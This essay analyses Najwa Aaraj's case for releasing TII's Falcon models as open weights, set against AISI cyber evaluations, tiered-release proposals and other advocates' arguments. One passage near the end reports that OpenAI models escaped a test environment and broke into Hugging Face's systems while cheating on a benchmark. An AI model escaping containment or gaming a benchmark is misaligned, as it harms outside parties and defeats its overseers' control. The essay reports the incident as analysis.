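AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 would succeed against a well-protected company.

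AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and concluded that open models were catching up. Lee and Barry's later figure is at the top of AISI's 2026 range, so it's unclear whether the gap was still narrowing by October. The two groups used different tests, and the closed models had made a large jump in April.

For the current Falcon models, these numbers mostly support the marginal-risk defence. Attackers can already download models that are only about half a year behind the best closed ones at hacking, and a 7B Falcon adds little to that. Those models are also cheap to run. One full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

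In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) extends the argument to Mythos, a closed Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. That goes too far if open models are six months behind. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but is "nervous about it" and doubts that "fine" was the right word. He points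 out that an attacker who finds a way into Firefox still has to get people to visit a malicious website. This is somewhat reassuring, but a couple of months is a short time to judge by.

The defence is also less certain to hold for future Falcons. Someone with only a laptop can't run GLM-5.3, so for that person Falcon H1R should be compared with other small models. It has close rivals of about its own size, so for now it still adds little to what an attacker can already do. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips trail the best AI by a year or less. If that pattern continues, a later Falcon of the same size could be far more useful to an attacker, and TII would have to judge the marginal risk again for each release.

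Arabic is another possible exception. Because Falcon-Emirati leads in dialect, it might help a fraudster write to Emiratis more convincingly than other open models could. TII offers the model through its own chat service, where it could at least look for abuse, as long as it doesn't release the weights.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with Aaraj's claim about safety research. If Falcon adds little danger because stronger open models exist, it probably adds little to safety research for the same reason. Arabic may be an exception here too, and so may Falcon-H1's unusual design, which researchers can't study in an ordinary transformer. Aaraj could reply that she is talking about open models in general, and on the podcast she does refer to "AI in general". But a defence of open models in general also has to cover GLM-5.3, and the developer of the most capable open model can't argue that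 a stronger one was already available.

### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer opens a model only as far as tests show is safe. The developer would first measure what the model can do in specific threat scenarios. If the risk is low, the developer would publish the weights, as TII does now. If the model crosses a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer would give the weights only to researchers whose identity and security it has checked, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a "sandbox" without getting a copy of the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

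The main difficulty is getting developers to use the same thresholds. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025, so one company could withhold a model as too dangerous while another published a similar one. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests, but Petropoulos and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. They also object that OpenAI's standard was not fixed. If each new model only has to be no more dangerous than those already available, every dangerous release makes the next one easier to justify.

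Better safeguards would let developers open more models. Researchers are trying to make models resist tampering, or to remove their dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Critics say these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around, but Petropoulos and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss them.

Tiered release would probably change little for TII at present, because Özcan and colleagues expect that many existing models would count as low-risk, and a 7B Falcon very likely would. With a more capable Falcon, Aaraj would have to choose between arguments that she now makes together. Approved researchers could still examine the weights, so much of the benefit to safety research would survive, but "the mass" would lose access, and an ordinary hospital could no longer train the model on its own premises.

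TII's licences and acceptable use policy regulate what users do after a release. A release threshold would bind TII by specifying a test result at which it would withhold the weights. Aaraj said on the podcast that TII's commitment to open models had "increased" since the first Falcon, and she attached no such condition. TII has sometimes launched a model without offering the weights, as it did with Falcon Arabic in May 2025, but its reasons may have been commercial or practical. A published threshold would let outsiders tell whether a model had stayed closed because of its risks.

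## How her case compares with those of other advocates

### The 2024 summit in Abu Dhabi

On 26 and 27 November 2024, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) hosted its first Open-Source AI Summit in Abu Dhabi. More than 300 people attended, with speakers from Meta, Google DeepMind, Oxford and elsewhere. Aaraj gave the opening remarks. In TII's published account, she says that Falcon and other open models speed up technical progress by bringing scientists and developers together.

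Aaraj's other statement about the summit, which mentions innovation "with equity and safety at its core", was a prepared text about what TII hoped for. TII had issued almost the same words on 30 October, four weeks before the summit, saying "we aim to foster" collaboration of this kind. In the version the Abu Dhabi Media Office published after the event, Aaraj says "we fostered". That version reads like a verdict on the discussions, but it doesn't show what the participants concluded about safety.

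Al Bannai gave more of an argument. A company with a closed model controls it, he said, "including the data you give it", so countries, companies and individuals need to decide who controls AI. Aaraj talks much more about who can use AI. She raises control when she speaks of sovereignty, but her main concern there is that the UAE should have its own technology, and she says little about the power of the large AI companies.

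Hacid was the most willing of the three to admit difficulties. He called open-source AI "far from simple" and listed control, policy, computing power and hardware as problems still to be addressed. He told Combs, in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case*, that people with good ideas are struggling to get computing power. He saw this as a reason for openness, presumably because a team that can't afford to train a large model can start from one that TII has already trained. Aaraj mentions none of these problems in her published remarks from the summit.

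Philip Torr, an Oxford professor, came closest to weighing benefits against harms. According to TII's paraphrase, he discussed potential drawbacks and regulation, and argued that the benefits of open-source AI outweigh the risks in the long term. The claim is hard to judge without his reasons, but it is only about the long term. Someone could accept it and still expect a few bad years first, or think that one particular model should stay closed. Aaraj doesn't weigh benefits against harms in her summit statements.

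### Reasons for releasing models

Other prominent advocates emphasise preventing the concentration of power more than Aaraj does. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, published a defence of open-source AI in July 2024. Combs quotes him saying that openness would give more people access and ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told TIME in 2023 that the biggest risk is a few organisations holding both the power and the understanding. He added that regulators can't regulate what they don't understand, so he thinks openness helps governments control AI as well as helping people use it.

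Eric Xing is the president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. In *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase* (Goldman, 2025), he says that open source "applies pressure on closed systems" and that without it fewer people could build with AI or understand it. Aaraj makes a similar case for access, but the two describe the national interest differently. Xing presents the university as an outpost of American research norms, including open source, in the Middle East, while Aaraj presents Falcon as an Emirati achievement. Hacid told Rest of World that TII was positioning Falcon as an "alternative in the global AI landscape".

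Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, joined the debate in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The open-weight model was close to the best American ones, and Washington began to consider restrictions. Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies and organisations (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). He wrote in the post that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion, and enable sovereignty" (reproduced in UNDP, 2026, *Open Models, Digital Sovereignty, and the Future of AI*).

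The letter's list of reasons is nearly the same as the one Aaraj gave the previous year, except that the letter is about American leadership and hers is about the UAE. A week before the letter, Chinese president Xi Jinping had also presented his country as the champion of openness. All three can be right that open weights reduce a user's dependence on a supplier, but the three countries can't all gain the lead they hope openness will bring.

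These reasons serve the interests of the people who give them. Huang acknowledged this in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), saying that "free AI should be great for chips", since cheaper models bring in more users who need hardware. Hugging Face needs models to host, and a young university needs students and a reputation. Natalia Vassilieva of the chip company Cerebras told Combs that her firm often has to persuade customers that opening their models is good for them. Cerebras has already been paid by then, but the customers would be giving away models they paid to train.

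But the other side has interests too. Axios counts OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money mainly from closed models, among the companies lobbying Washington to shut out Chinese models. Both are also Nvidia customers, so Huang had something to lose by contradicting them. OpenAI later signed the letter he had shared. Microsoft's full list of signatories (2026) had more than 270 names by 3 August, but did not include Anthropic, TII or MBZUAI.

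### How much to release

Meta has changed its practice more than its stated reasons. A year after his defence of open source, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which Fortune (2025) took to mean that Meta might scale back. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed product. *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had promised open models would follow.

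On 10 August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it would also release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta released those weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the same model.

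So the claim that Meta has abandoned open models is out of date, though the episode shows how much a company's openness can depend on its competitive position. TII has released weights more steadily since 2023, perhaps because it doesn't have to reassure investors, but its policy depends on a single government continuing to pay.

Here is how Muse Spark Open compares with the largest Falcon-H1 and with K2 Think V2, a reasoning model that MBZUAI released in January 2026 with the Emirati company G42 and Cerebras.

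| | Falcon-H1-34B | Muse Spark Open | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 816 billion | 70 billion |
| Memory for weights at 2 bytes each | 68 GB | 1,632 GB | 140 GB |
| Training data | Small sample | None mentioned at launch | Published |
| Training code | None found | None mentioned at launch | Published |

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that people can run the model at home. This takes two high-end Apple desktops with 512 GB of memory each, and the weights must be rounded to fit because they need 1,632 GB at full size. A small Falcon is much more practical for the people Aaraj calls "the mass". Meta's Muse Glimmer competes more directly with the small Falcon models. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that it outperforms open models of around 30 billion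 parameters from Google and Alibaba.

The licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms" under which many developers, though evidently not all, can use the model for free. Falcon is more open on this point, because TII charges nobody under its current licence.

K2 Think V2 is more open than either. According to Fast Company Middle East's *The UAE’s big bet on openness is paying off*, MBZUAI released the training data, details of how it selected that data, the exact instructions for building the model, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The training code is available through the LLM360 project.

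This matters in practice for Aaraj's argument about safety. If K2 gave worse advice about one group of patients than another, a researcher could search the training text for a likely cause and test the checkpoints to see when the fault appeared. Someone with enough computing power could retrain the model without the suspect text. Falcon's users mostly have to rely on TII for such explanations. Hacid told Combs that open source gives people "access to the whole system", which describes K2 much better than Falcon.

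K2 also shows that neither state money nor Emirati policy can explain why TII holds back its data and code, because MBZUAI is state-funded and based in the same city. But MBZUAI is a university, and universities earn their reputation from research that others can repeat. ATRC has a separate arm for turning TII's work into businesses, and TII may want to keep some know-how for that purpose. TII may also lack the right to republish some of its training text. Aaraj could reasonably defend TII on either ground, but in her main statements on openness she treats "open source" as a single thing and doesn't discuss how much of a model to publish.

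### Answers to misuse

Hacid has said more than Aaraj about preventing misuse of Falcon. He told Rest of World that TII removes harmful content, trains its models with human feedback, and works with international AI safety organisations, which he didn't name. TII was also building tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse. Such tools would work on a hospital's private server only if the software sent information back to TII. The hospital would then lose some of the privacy that Aaraj gives as a reason to choose an open model.

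Part of Delangue's case is that Hugging Face, as the host, can enforce community standards that stop harmful models from spreading, according to TIME's paraphrase. Taking down a popular page does make a model harder to find, but a host can't delete copies that people have already downloaded. Hugging Face also has thousands of models whose safeguards were deliberately removed, which suggests that its standards are either fairly permissive or hard to enforce.

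Zuckerberg gives the most ambitious answer, arguing in his August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that safety comes from a balance of power. He says that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use it to repair their systems and would usually have more computing power than the attackers.

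This is plausible for a large company that can install a repair within hours. It is weaker for a small clinic that updates its software twice a year, since attackers could exploit published fixes in the meantime, as in the Firefox tests. The argument also applies poorly to biology, where nobody can send out an update that makes people immune to a new pathogen. Zuckerberg says he approaches biological risk with "additional humility", and points out that harmful compounds have been within reach of bad actors for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. But the necessary expertise was scarce during that period, and a capable model might make it easier to obtain.

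Nvidia has a better example. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face investigated, closed AI tools blocked parts of the analysis because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

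Aaraj's interviews lack concrete cases like this one. But it is a single incident, reported by a company that profits from open models. Closed developers could also meet some of the need by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in SaferAI's test, which probably helped make it useful to Hugging Face and would also make it useful to criminals.

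Nvidia's position on AI agents is close to what Aaraj told Fast Company Middle East. The company says that an agent's safety depends on its identity, permissions and logs as well as on whether its weights are open. Nvidia and TII are also partners in a joint AI and robotics laboratory.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Huang shared, is franker about the risks than Aaraj's main statements on openness. Its signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same point when he argues against releasing increasingly capable models. The two sides therefore agree that a release is permanent, but they disagree about whether it helps defenders more than attackers. The answer could well differ between a model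 that writes good Arabic and one that finds unknown flaws in software.

### When to withhold a model

Of these advocates, only Zuckerberg leads a company that has announced a safety test for releasing weights. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and evaluated it for the most severe risks, and that the model met the thresholds Meta's own framework requires for release. This implies that Meta would not release a failing model in that form. This is a real commitment, though Meta both sets the thresholds and judges the results. It published detailed results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would come later, when nobody could reverse the release. Users may also be able to undo the extra safety training with the fine-tuning tools that Meta recommends.

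Zuckerberg's general attitude has moved the other way. In 2025 he wanted to be careful about opening models, but in the 2026 essay he wants to be "extremely careful" about restricting what people can use. He proposes that developers give the government early versions of new models during training, so that engineers can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access. This would help with both closed and open models, as long as engineers finished the repairs before the weights were released.

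Huang does not name a level of ability at which he would withhold a model. He told Axios that Anthropic should offer even Mythos, its restricted hacking model, to "everyone", and that companies should make powerful models safer through testing and quick fixes. But he asked for Mythos "as a service", and quick fixes suit a service much better than downloaded weights. The letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models but gives no criteria for when a restriction would be timely.

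Delangue is more accommodating. He told TIME that developers can use Hugging Face to share a model with only some people, for example for research, and he presented this as a way to make releases safer. He left the decision to each developer and named no danger that would require limiting access. Xing isn't quoted on withholding in his conversation with Goldman.

TII's nearest equivalent comes from Hacid. He told Rest of World that the institute keeps the right to change its terms or add governance measures if safety concerns arise. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power*, he argues that responsible release practices will matter more than secrecy. Aaraj could build on both points, since a release practice can include a decision to wait. Changing the terms after release would be a much weaker safeguard, because it would mainly restrain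 users already willing to follow the rules.
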